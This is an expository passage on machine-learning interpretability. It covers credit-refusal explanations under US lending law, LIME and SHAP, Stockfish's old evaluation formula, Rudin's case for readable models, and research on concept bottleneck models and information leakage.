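On a new test of broad comparisons, the original networks agreed with the majority of people between 36% and 57% of the time, which rose to between 66% and 69% after the training. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others about 62% of the time, so the retrained networks predicted the typical answer slightly better than one person did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that handles text and images, performed about as well as the better original networks or slightly better.

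The networks also improved at tasks that did not involve judging similarity. The team froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its features, using one labelled picture per category. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and one network became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising breeds of pet. All the networks also improved on tests where the pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, where accuracy rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that these gains were comparable to those of the best methods designed to improve robustness.

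This approach uses human knowledge without giving the network a list of concepts, unlike a concept bottleneck model, which has to predict named concepts first. Training moved the networks' representations of lizards closer to those of other animals and further from those of plants, without explicitly labeling lizards as animals.

The human judgements may not account for all of the improvement after training, because the teacher was itself a strong network and may have passed on other useful knowledge. The team also compared an aligned network with an unaligned baseline. Where the two differed on similarity, every participant in a further study agreed more often with the aligned network, while the baseline relied more on superficial style. This supports the claim that the human judgements made the representation more like a person's, but it doesn't measure how much they contributed to robustness.

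The method also has limits that more training on the same answers would not remove. People judge similarity differently depending on context, and a single score for each pair of pictures can't represent that. Judgements may also vary between individuals and cultures. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgements contain errors and contradictions, so a network that matched them perfectly might not be the most useful one.

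## How explanations depended on hand-made features

A program that adds up named features produces an explanation along with its answer, because each part of the total has a name. Samuel could print the terms of his checkers program and see how much each one counted. A model that uses a learned representation often still adds up features, but those features have no names. Credit scoring illustrates the difference, because US lenders have to give reasons when they refuse a loan.

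### A scorecard with three features

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each feature and compares the total with a pass mark. Suppose a lender uses three features and a pass mark of 80. Using less than 30% of a credit card limit earns 35 points, using 30% to 70% earns 20, and using more earns 5. No late payments in two years earns 45 points, one earns 25, and more earn 5. A credit history of over seven years earns 40 points, two to seven years earns 25, and a shorter one earns 10.

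An applicant who uses 85% of the limit, has one late payment and has a four-year history gets 5 + 25 + 25 = 55 points, so the lender refuses the application. To find the reasons, the lender can compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average for applicants who barely passed.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit used | 5 | 22 | 17 |
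| Late payments | 25 | 36 | 11 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 24 | −1 |
| Total | 55 | 82 | 27 |

The applicant was turned down mainly for heavy use of the card, and secondly for the late payment. The length of the history isn't a reason, because the applicant did slightly better on it than people who passed. The scorecard also shows that paying the card down below 30% would add 30 points and bring the total to 85, which is enough to pass. Removing the late payment, if it was recorded wrongly, would add only 20, which is not enough.

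The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, gives this method as one of two examples in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The other method compares the applicant with the average for all applicants. If those averages are 20, 41 and 33, the shortfalls become 15, 16 and 8, and the late payment moves to first place. So even a three-line scorecard has no single correct ranking of reasons, but both rankings are in terms that the applicant understands.

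### The same sum over hidden units

Suppose the lender feeds the same information to a network with two hidden units. The last layer still computes a weighted sum, with weights of −30 and 40. For this applicant, the hidden units have values of 0.9 and 0.2, and the averages for people who just passed are 0.3 and 0.5. The first unit contributes −30 × 0.6 = −18 points and the second 40 × (−0.3) = −12. This arithmetic is as exact as the scorecard's, but the letter to the applicant would have to give "hidden unit 1" as the main reason.

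The contributions also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Replacing the first unit with the sum of the two, keeping the second, and changing the weights to −30 and 70 gives every applicant the same score as before. But the applicant's values are now 1.1 and 0.2, the averages are 0.8 and 0.5, and the contributions are −9 and −21, so the second unit has become the main reason for the same refusal. A lender could mix the columns of a scorecard in the same way, but nobody would, because people don't talk about "card use plus late payments." The columns' names give people a reason to prefer one breakdown over another.

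People can sometimes work out what a unit responds to, as Rumelhart and colleagues did with the six units of their family-tree network. This is much harder when a network has thousands of units and most respond to mixtures of things.

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell described the underlying problem as one of three kinds of opacity. Some systems are opaque because companies keep them secret, and others because most people can't read code. The third kind would remain even if companies published everything and everyone could read code. It comes from a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and human reasoning, which works in small steps with meaningful concepts. Training adjusts the hidden units only to reduce the error, so any match with a human concept is a by-product.

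### Attributing a decision to the inputs

The usual way to explain a model with unnamed units is to ignore the units and measure how much each input mattered. *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, introduced LIME, which works on any model. For a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the original model's output from which patches were visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original picture. The patches with the largest weights in the linear model are the explanation. For text, LIME removes words instead.

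SHAP, published by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, divides the credit among features using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory. The program switches features one at a time from a reference value to their actual value, measures how much each switch changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. The order makes no difference when a model only adds, as the three-feature scorecard does. If the reference is the averages for people who just passed, each feature's Shapley value on that scorecard is its shortfall with a minus sign.

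Both methods explain a prediction in terms of the model's inputs, so they work best when those inputs already have names. For a network that takes the columns of a loan application as input, SHAP produces a contribution for "late payments", but for an image network it produces contributions for pixels, which have no such names.

An explanation that only marks pixels can be enough to expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one to tell huskies from wolves, using pictures in which all the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 students trained in machine learning, 10 said they trusted it before seeing LIME's explanations, and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25. LIME had only marked patches in the background, so the students had to supply the concept "snow" themselves. They could do so because the snow was in a different part of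 the picture from the animal.

A map of important pixels can't separate the right cue from the wrong one when both are in the same place. In Geirhos and colleagues' picture of a cat with elephant skin, a network that used the cat's shape and one that used the skin could both give high scores to patches along the animal's body. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives another example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Two maps of the same photograph, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", look almost the same. They show which part of the picture mattered, but not what about it looked like a dog or a flute.

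Researchers also disagree about how to check whether an attribution is accurate. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several tests. One keeps only the words that the explanation picked out and measures how far the model's confidence falls, with a smaller fall being better. Another deletes those words, and a larger fall is better. Suppose a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word alone makes a model 95% sure that the review is negative. An explanation that picks out only "dreadful" passes the first test perfectly but fails the second completely, because "awful" remains. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice of test depends on what the explanation is for.

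### Stockfish's named terms

Chess players had a version of the scorecard until 2023, when Stockfish's developers deleted the program's classical formula. The fullest complaint in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* came from amchess, who develops a Stockfish variant called ShashChess. Amchess accepted that the old formula was weaker than the network, but said it was still better than any human player and that its dozen or so factors corresponded to those in traditional strategy books. A developer could switch factors on or off to imitate the thinking of a player at a certain level, whereas Stockfish's own handicap mode just makes more random mistakes at lower settings. Players could also compare the formula's evaluation with the network's to find where "the 'inhuman' takes over."

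Anyone can download the network and read every weight, so Amchess was not quite right to call it a combination of thousands of factors and weights, "both unknown". But the weights have no meaning in chess. Amchess also mentioned another way to get a humanlike opponent, which is to train a network on games between people, as the Maia project does. Such a network can reproduce the moves of weaker players, but it still has no king-safety term to switch off.

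Other forum users thought the complaint was exaggerated. One reply in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* pointed out that standard Stockfish had never let users adjust individual terms. Only modified versions did, and their developers could keep the old code, as amchess was doing. Stockfish's aim was to play as well as possible, and a large block of code that nobody was improving made maintenance harder. People who wanted a weaker or more adjustable opponent had plenty of other programs. These points answer the complaint about access, but they don't dispute that people could read the formula in a way they can't read the network.

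When Stockfish used the formula, its command for breaking down a score printed a table with rows for mobility, king safety, passed pawns, space and so on. For the network, the command removes each piece except the kings in turn and reports how much the score changes. This attributes the score to inputs, as before, but the inputs are pieces instead of pixels. A player might learn that a knight is worth four pawns in this position, but not whether that is because it attacks the king or holds up a dangerous pawn.

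The formula was harder to understand than its row titles suggest, though. Its king-safety term squared a weighted sum of more than ten quantities, and its weights came from test games rather than from asking players. A program also chooses its move by searching millions of positions, so the table explained the score of one position but omitted most of the reason for the move.

### The law on refusing credit

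Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The CFPB's Regulation B, as quoted on BankersOnline, a forum for bankers, requires those reasons to be specific, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not sufficient. Under the CFPB commentary, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender must include every principal reason, although giving more than four is unlikely to help.

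The rule requires little beyond the name of the feature. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. The lender must list "age of automobile" if that was a real reason, even if the applicant can't see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's two methods assume that each factor has its own score, which is true of a scorecard but not of a neural network or a large set of boosted trees.

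Congress required the notice partly because it expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they had to explain their decisions, according to the legislative history that Shanklin and colleagues cite. Congress also wanted the notice to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances next time. A made-up but plausible reason would defeat both purposes.

The CFPB has issued and then withdrawn its guidance on complex models. In a 2022 circular, quoted by ABA Banking Journal (2022), it wrote that a lender can't excuse itself by saying that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". A second circular dealt with the sample refusal form, which has a checklist of common reasons. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) reports that ticking a box was enough only if it gave a specific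 and principal reason for the refusal. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, while it reviewed them (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final.

The duty still stands in December 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a rule that took effect on 21 July ended the use of statistical evidence of unequal effects under the Act, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted credit programmes for particular groups. It did not change the notice requirements, as Shanklin and colleagues confirm. Regulation B makes no exception for complicated models, so withdrawing the circulars removed a clear statement of the duty but did not change it.

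In April 2026 three federal bank supervisors also replaced their guidance on managing the risks of models. *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinds a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, among other documents. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained in November that a new OCC framework for AI doesn't address the risk of models refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The article relies entirely on the group's account.

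Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. Banks there will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. That should help people find errors, but the list won't show which data led to the refusal. The applicant in the scorecard example would see a four-year credit history on the list, even though it took no points off their score.

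### Shapley values as refusal reasons

Lenders who use complex models therefore need a way to turn a prediction into a few named reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a method, which Shanklin and colleagues examine in detail. The method groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, uses an approved applicant's profile as the reference, and computes each factor's Shapley value. The factors with the largest values become the reasons.

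The difficulty arises when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy card use together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The history's Shapley value is 2, because it adds nothing in the half of all orders where it switches before the card use, and 4 in the other half. Card use also has a value of 2, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either the history or the card use would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either listed factor. If the card-use figure was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

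Ranking factors by how much fixing each one alone would help doesn't solve the problem. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the regulation does not settle how to rank interacting factors, but they find grounds for choosing a reference close to the pass mark, since the notice should show where the applicant fell short. The Wells Fargo method allows this, although the example given for it uses a much stronger profile.

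This is a smaller loss than the one with pixels, because people named the inputs and so every candidate reason still has a name. If a lender instead used a network to summarise an applicant's bank transactions as a few hundred learned numbers and scored those, the factors "actually scored" would have no names, and the lender would have to trace each number back to the transactions. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) advises lenders to test whether an explanation method is reliable in the setting where they use it.

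### How readable the old systems were

In computer vision, the loss of readable features is easy to exaggerate, because learned features replaced hand-made ones that were already unreadable. The image classifiers that AlexNet beat described a photograph by thousands of counts of visual words that nobody had named. Knowing the reason for each step of SIFT did not explain why the program had called a particular picture a bus.

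Naming the features doesn't guarantee that people can understand the model either. One of Burrell's examples is a spam filter whose features are ordinary words. Anyone can look up the weight of each word, but the classification of an email depends on many small contributions, some from harmless words like "our" and "visit". A person would explain why an email is a scam by describing the story it tells, which the filter has no feature for. Deep Blue's chess features were similarly hard to follow because there were 8,000 of them.

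Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that people use "interpretable" to mean several things and often don't say which. They may mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each input and weight has a meaning, or that the training method has known guarantees. They may also mean only that someone can produce an explanation afterwards. Linear models have better guarantees than neural networks, but to match a network's accuracy they often need many heavily processed features, which can make them less interpretable than the network in the other senses.

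Lipton also warned against reading too much into a single weight. Vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated against flu, so a model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether its other features include old age and weak immunity. Likewise, the points for one feature in a scorecard can depend on which others the lender included. The shortfalls correctly describe how the scorecard reached its total, but they don't show what causes people to default.

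### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin thinks people who make important decisions using tabular data should stop explaining complex models and use simple ones. She argues that an explanation of a black box has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model in every case, the model would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads people in the other 10% of cases, and they can't tell which cases those are.

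Rudin argues that when the data is structured and the features are meaningful, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can use more than a hundred pieces of information, but on data from Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. Readers can see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women, and they may well object to it.

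Credit data gave a similar result. In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a contest in which teams had to build a black box for predicting loan repayment and then explain it. Rudin's team found that deep networks and simpler methods differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point, and entered a readable model instead of a black box.

Rudin limits the claim to what is often true of data that people have already turned into meaningful columns. Tschalzev and colleagues' Kaggle study found that columns made by experts narrow the differences between models. Where the answer depends on many interactions between columns, a complex model may still be a few points more accurate. But a lender with a table of named features should at least build the readable model and measure how much accuracy it would lose by using it before choosing a complex one. The argument doesn't extend to raw pixels or audio,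 which have no meaningful columns to start from.

### Patterns without a human name

Some learned features may be impossible to describe in human terms, including the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found to be predictive. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked what such features are. They might be real patterns in the world that people can't perceive, or artefacts produced by the way a network processes its input, much as a lens flare comes from light scattering inside a camera. A flare isn't an object in the scene, but someone who understands lenses can use it to work out where the sun was.

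Whether a pattern is real or an artefact affects what a good explanation would look like. If it is real, limiting explanations to familiar concepts would discard knowledge, and scientists might do better to study the pattern and name it. If it is an artefact, people need to know how it arises before they can tell when to rely on it. The patterns Ilyas and colleagues found worked across several network designs, so they are not quirks of a single network. But they could still be artefacts, because the designs may share ways of processing images.

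Biologists can sometimes use a predicted protein structure without knowing which features produced it, because they can check the prediction against a laboratory measurement. Someone refused a loan can't check the decision this way, because the lender never finds out whether that person would have repaid it.

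## Models made to reason through human concepts (2020 to 2026)

Rudin's case for readable models depends on data with named columns, which photographs lack. A *concept bottleneck model* tries to supply them by learning to turn an image into a list of named concepts, such as "black wings" or "curved beak". It then derives its answer from that list.

### From image to concepts to label

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an idea from about 2009, which was to predict human-chosen concepts first and then use them to predict the final label. End-to-end networks had soon overtaken the earlier versions in accuracy. The model has the form f(g(x)), where g predicts k concepts from an image x, and f predicts the final label from those k numbers. To convert an ordinary network, a developer resizes one layer to k units and trains each unit to match one concept. The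 training images need concept labels as well as final labels, but new images need neither. People choose the concepts, as they chose hand-made features, but g learns to detect them.

There are several ways to train the two parts. In *independent* training, f learns from the true concepts while g separately learns to predict them, so f first meets g's mistakes when the model is in use. *Sequential* training fits g first and then trains f on g's predictions. *Joint* training adjusts both at once to minimise

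label error + λ × (sum of the concept errors),

where λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ near zero, the result is an ordinary network.

Koh and colleagues tested all of these on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The second was distinguishing 200 bird species in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts.

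| Model | Knee grade, root-mean-square error | Bird species wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary network, concepts as an extra training target | 0.425 | 16.2 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network, and the sequential one matched it with about a quarter of the data. Radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts cover most of what the grade depends on. On the birds, the best bottleneck model was 2.4 points worse than the ordinary network. The network in the last row also had to predict the concepts but could use other information for its answer, and it made the fewest mistakes on birds. The bottleneck models therefore did worse on birds because their answers could depend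 only on the concepts, not because they had to learn them.

### Correcting a concept

If the model predicts a bone spur where an X-ray shows only a blemish, a radiologist can correct that one value and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Replacing two concepts per X-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model did best because its f had been trained on true values. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when corrected because its units did not match their named concepts well. Corrections also helped on the bird task, but that test assumed experts never misjudge a concept.

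Training a network to predict concepts can also make it rely less on shortcuts, such as identifying a bird by its background. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, such as forest paths for one cuckoo, then changed the pairings for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong and the joint bottleneck 48%. Many species share a wing colour, so the wing-colour unit was trained on many backgrounds, and each background was less useful for predicting the colour. A different list of concepts might not have reduced the errors.

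### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and its exact value can carry information beyond the named concept. Researchers call this *leakage*. Suppose a network gives every crow 0.91 for "black wings" and every raven 0.94. Both scores round to yes, but f can use the difference between them to tell the species apart.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) formally defines a score as leaking information about the answer if I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it and Y is the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a bird is equally likely to be a crow or a raven, the true concept "black wings" provides 0 bits about which it is, while a leaky score that distinguishes the two provides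 1 bit. A score can leak information about other concepts in the same way.

Training does little to keep other information out of a concept unit because, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out, a unit can hold such information and still predict its concept well. The paper proposes the Minimal CBM, which also predicts the unit's value from the concept. This discourages the unit from holding anything the concept can't account for.

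In an extreme case, the concepts' names make no difference. Many recent models compute both the concept scores and the final prediction as weighted sums, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. If an image's description is the numbers a and b, and the two concept scores are a + b and a − b, then three times the first score plus the second is 4a + 2b. Other weights give any other weighted sum of a and b, whatever the scores are called. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such models to sort photographs into 100 categories with random strings of letters, or terms from Roman law, as the "concepts", and the models still got more than 85% right.

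Adding a nonlinear function to the first stage breaks this equivalence. With this change, accuracy with meaningless words fell by about 25 percentage points but stayed far above the 1% expected from guessing. With sensible concepts, the modified model reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same image features.

Leakage can also make corrections harmful. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) used generated pictures of robots whose type depended on their body parts according to a known rule. When a program that matches images to text supplied the concept labels, correcting every concept lowered a bottleneck model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Simply rounding the model's own concept scores to yes or no, without changing any answer, lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the model must have been using the fractions.

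### The bird audit

CUB is the standard test for these models. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (October 2026) tested how much of the published accuracy the concepts could explain. They gave several kinds of classifier the true concepts for each photograph, as a person had recorded them. The best classifier identified the bird species 37.5% of the time, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%.

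Part of the gap comes from the labels. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues had taken a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, even if the bird's legs are out of sight. A model can get all of these right by recognising the species and giving that species' labels. The voted labels match the annotators' records for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so a model that reported just what the annotators saw would score about 82%. The usual models score about 95%. The labels do not explain the whole gap, because a joint bottleneck trained on the individual records still identified 58% of the birds.

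The 37% figure is a reference point. A model that uses only what its concepts name could exceed it, though nobody knows by how much, because the labels are noisy and leave out detail. A single paid online worker labelled each photograph, and some marked the colour of a tail that wasn't in the picture. The labels are also yes-or-no, so two birds with brown wings of clearly different shades may get the same label. A model that used the difference in shade would still be relying on the wing.

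To find where the extra information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the 224 by 224 pixel image each concept score could depend on. They then froze the scores and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from them.

| Area behind each score | Concepts right, voted labels (%) | Species recovered from the scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72 |
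| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 43 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 16 |

Most of the fall from 72% to 43% probably came from losing clues elsewhere in the picture, such as the bird's overall appearance. But some concepts, such as a wing pattern, may not fit in a small patch, and the networks differed in more than patch size. Training the 33-pixel network to predict the species as well raised the accuracy with which the species could be recovered from the concept scores to 55%, but lowered the accuracy of the concept scores themselves to 71%.

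Small patches made it possible to check where each score came from. With voted labels, the strongest patch was near the right spot for 80% of head and bill concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network often scored the belly using patches on the head, the easiest part to tell species by. With individual labels, the figures were 59% for head and bill concepts and 46% for body concepts. A birder who corrected the belly colour in the voted-label network would be changing a number that f had learned to use as evidence about the head. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections directly, and their results cover one dataset.

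### Side channels and concept embeddings

The simplest way to recover lost accuracy is to add a *side channel*, a set of unnamed units that carry information from the image to the last stage alongside the concepts. The drawback, which Koh and colleagues had already noted, is that if the side channel also carries evidence about wing colour, a person who corrects the wing-colour score changes only part of the wing-colour evidence the model uses.

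*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures this dependence by replacing the side channel's output with something that doesn't depend on the image. The model's independence score is the share of predictions that stay the same, so if 600 of 1,000 stay the same, the score is 0.6. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient.

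A side channel can be necessary even when the list of concepts is complete. Suppose the concepts are the two inputs of XOR and the last stage is a linear classifier, which can't compute XOR. The side channel can carry "first but not second" and "second but not first", which the classifier only has to add. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) warns that an incomplete list and an unsuitable last stage are hard to tell apart, since both lower accuracy and increase leakage. On the bird data, a more flexible last stage barely helped, so the main problem was the recorded concepts.

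Debot and Marra also trained models with a penalty for changing their answer when the side channel is off. In a model that judged from photographs whether people looked young, many of the largest weights had belonged to unnamed units. With the penalty, the largest weights moved to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. Accuracy fell much more when a linear last stage had to add two handwritten digits, and that model could not be accurate while relying on its concepts.

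*Concept embedding models* put the extra information inside the concepts. For each concept, the network computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's score. A score of 0.8 gives 0.8 times the first list plus 0.2 times the second. To correct the concept, a person sets the score to 1 or 0, which selects one of the lists. But both lists come from the image, so they can also contain information about the rest of the bird.

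In the bird audit, a concept embedding model identified the species correctly 76.9% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a joint bottleneck. A linear classifier that received only the embedding model's concept scores got 69.7%. With labels for individual photographs, the model got 67.5% and the classifier 52.2%, so about 15 points came from information that a user reading the scores would not see. Blurring the body part a concept refers to lowered that concept's score by an average of 0.034, barely more than blurring a random area did, but it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

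### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a bottleneck trained to avoid leakage identified 47.6% of the species. A hybrid with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well.

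In this account, leakage is *benign* if the unnamed part holds what the concepts lack and each concept's information stays in the part a person can change. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, and a large hybrid trained in the usual way hardly responds to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore runs the model a second time during training, with every concept set to its true value, and penalises wrong answers on that run too. Trained this way, the hybrid improved steadily as the simulated user corrected more concepts.

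The model with leakage also seemed to use the concepts sensibly. For a typical species, it shared about 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted concepts with the model without leakage, compared with about 4.5 for two models without leakage trained from different random starts. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because hundreds of smaller weights can together outweigh the five largest, and something outside the named concepts produced the extra 26 points of accuracy.

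Espinosa Zarlenga replies to such worries that a model with an incomplete list of concepts can give only a partial explanation, whether or not it leaks. That is true of explaining the bird, but a user can completely trace a strict bottleneck's decision, because it depends only on the concepts. A birdwatcher would probably take the extra accuracy, but a lender has to state every principal reason for a refusal, and any of the 500 unnamed units could be one. Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be benign but want developers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

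### Concepts found first and named afterwards

Another approach takes the list of concepts from the network itself. The strongest recent claim for this approach comes from *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026). AnyBottle starts with a frozen image network and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal descriptions as combinations of a few patterns from a list of thousands. At this stage, the patterns have no names.

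The team trains an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on the frozen network's output, and then builds a bottleneck to match it:

1. The program finds the images on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher.
2. It looks for regions of those images that the teacher relies on and the bottleneck ignores, and lists the patterns active there.
3. It adds the pattern that best explains the remaining difference, retrains the bottleneck and repeats.
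4. When further patterns stop helping, it trains a final linear stage that also works with only the first few patterns on the list.
5. An automated system proposes a name for each chosen pattern, for example by editing images to see what switches it on.

On a set of ten easily distinguished categories, the eleventh round added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped the model recognize chainsaws, and the fifteenth added small spheres, which helped it recognize golf balls. Across six image collections, the bottlenecks used 145 concepts on average and were 0.4 percentage points less accurate than their teachers. Easy images needed very few concepts. Two were enough to make the model over 90% confident that one picture showed a gorilla, while a picture of a polar bear took 14 to reach 95%. On two text collections, bottlenecks of about 100 concepts came within 0.2 percentage points of the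 accuracy of similar teachers.

The teacher is a small classifier on the same frozen network, so the comparison shows that the bottleneck loses little accuracy given that network's features, but it doesn't show that the model matches the best end-to-end network for each task. Four of the six image collections also have only 10 to 20 categories. Skin lesions were harder, and the bottleneck needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own final accuracy on them.

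In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) report a similarly small gap on 11 image collections, with an average accuracy of 86.97% compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the same network. On the birds, their model was slightly ahead, at 84.80% against 84.54%. Their method also starts from patterns in the network, but a language model describes each pattern and discards those that seem irrelevant or impossible to see. The program then rebuilds each image's description from the text descriptions of a few concepts. Its accuracy doesn't show that the concepts' names are correct, because a large enough set of words might rebuild the descriptions whatever the words meant, although allowing only a few per image makes this harder.

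These methods give up the guarantee that a concept means what a person meant by it. A radiologist who wants "bone spur" on the list may not find it, and a pattern named "bone spur" may respond to something slightly different. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet verified the automatic names, though a list of 145 concepts is short enough for a person to check. Their program also chooses concepts by how well they agree with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will copy it.

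### Incomplete lists and complete ones

Skirzyński and colleagues wrote the rule for identifying their robots, so they knew exactly which concepts it used. Their results can therefore show whether human concepts limit a model or the list just lacked some, which the bird results alone can't. An ordinary network identified 88% of the robots. A bottleneck with the complete list got only 84.5% on its own, mainly because it couldn't detect some concepts, such as whether a robot had knees. With every concept corrected, it got 92.0%.

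The team then replaced the concept of pointed or flat feet with six specific foot shapes, those an annotator would have seen in the training pictures. The test included four new shapes, for which all six concepts were false. Even with every concept corrected, this bottleneck was only 85.7% accurate. It correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet but 77% of those with new ones, compared with 93% and 91% for the bottleneck with the complete concept list. Concept embeddings and two other designs with access to extra image information did not beat the ordinary network either.

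This is close to a controlled comparison of the two lists, and the missing concept clearly caused most of the loss. The comparison with the ordinary network is less fair, because the bottleneck received information from the corrections that the network never had. When a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time corrected every concept, the bottleneck with the complete list got only 86.0%.

In a second task, which needed no corrections, the models judged whether completed Sudoku grids were valid and could leave a grid to a person if they were unsure. There were 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. With the required accuracy set at 99%, the bottleneck handled about 80% of the grids by itself, compared with under 3% for the ordinary network. The models trained on at most 1,000 grids, and the concepts split a hard problem into 27 easier ones.

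Human concepts therefore don't necessarily limit accuracy, and they can raise it considerably when the list is complete and the model can detect what is on it. The bird results mainly show that 112 yes-or-no labels are an incomplete and coarse description of a bird. AnyBottle shows that a short list can be nearly sufficient, but people didn't choose that list, so it doesn't show that the existing vocabulary of birders or doctors would be enough. The lists for the robots and the Sudoku grids were complete because people had defined the answers in terms of the listed concepts. Nobody has written such a list for bird photographs, and Samuel's experience with checkers masters suggests that experts may not be able to put all the relevant concepts into words.

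## Looking for human concepts inside learned representations (2018 to 2026)

A network may learn human concepts even if nobody trains it to predict them. Rumelhart and colleagues found the concepts "generation" and "branch of the family" by looking at the weights into six hidden units. A layer of AlphaZero's chess network has 16,384 numbers, far too many to check by eye. Since about 2018, researchers have used statistical tools to find out whether the concepts that people shared with older programs are missing from such networks or just hard to find.

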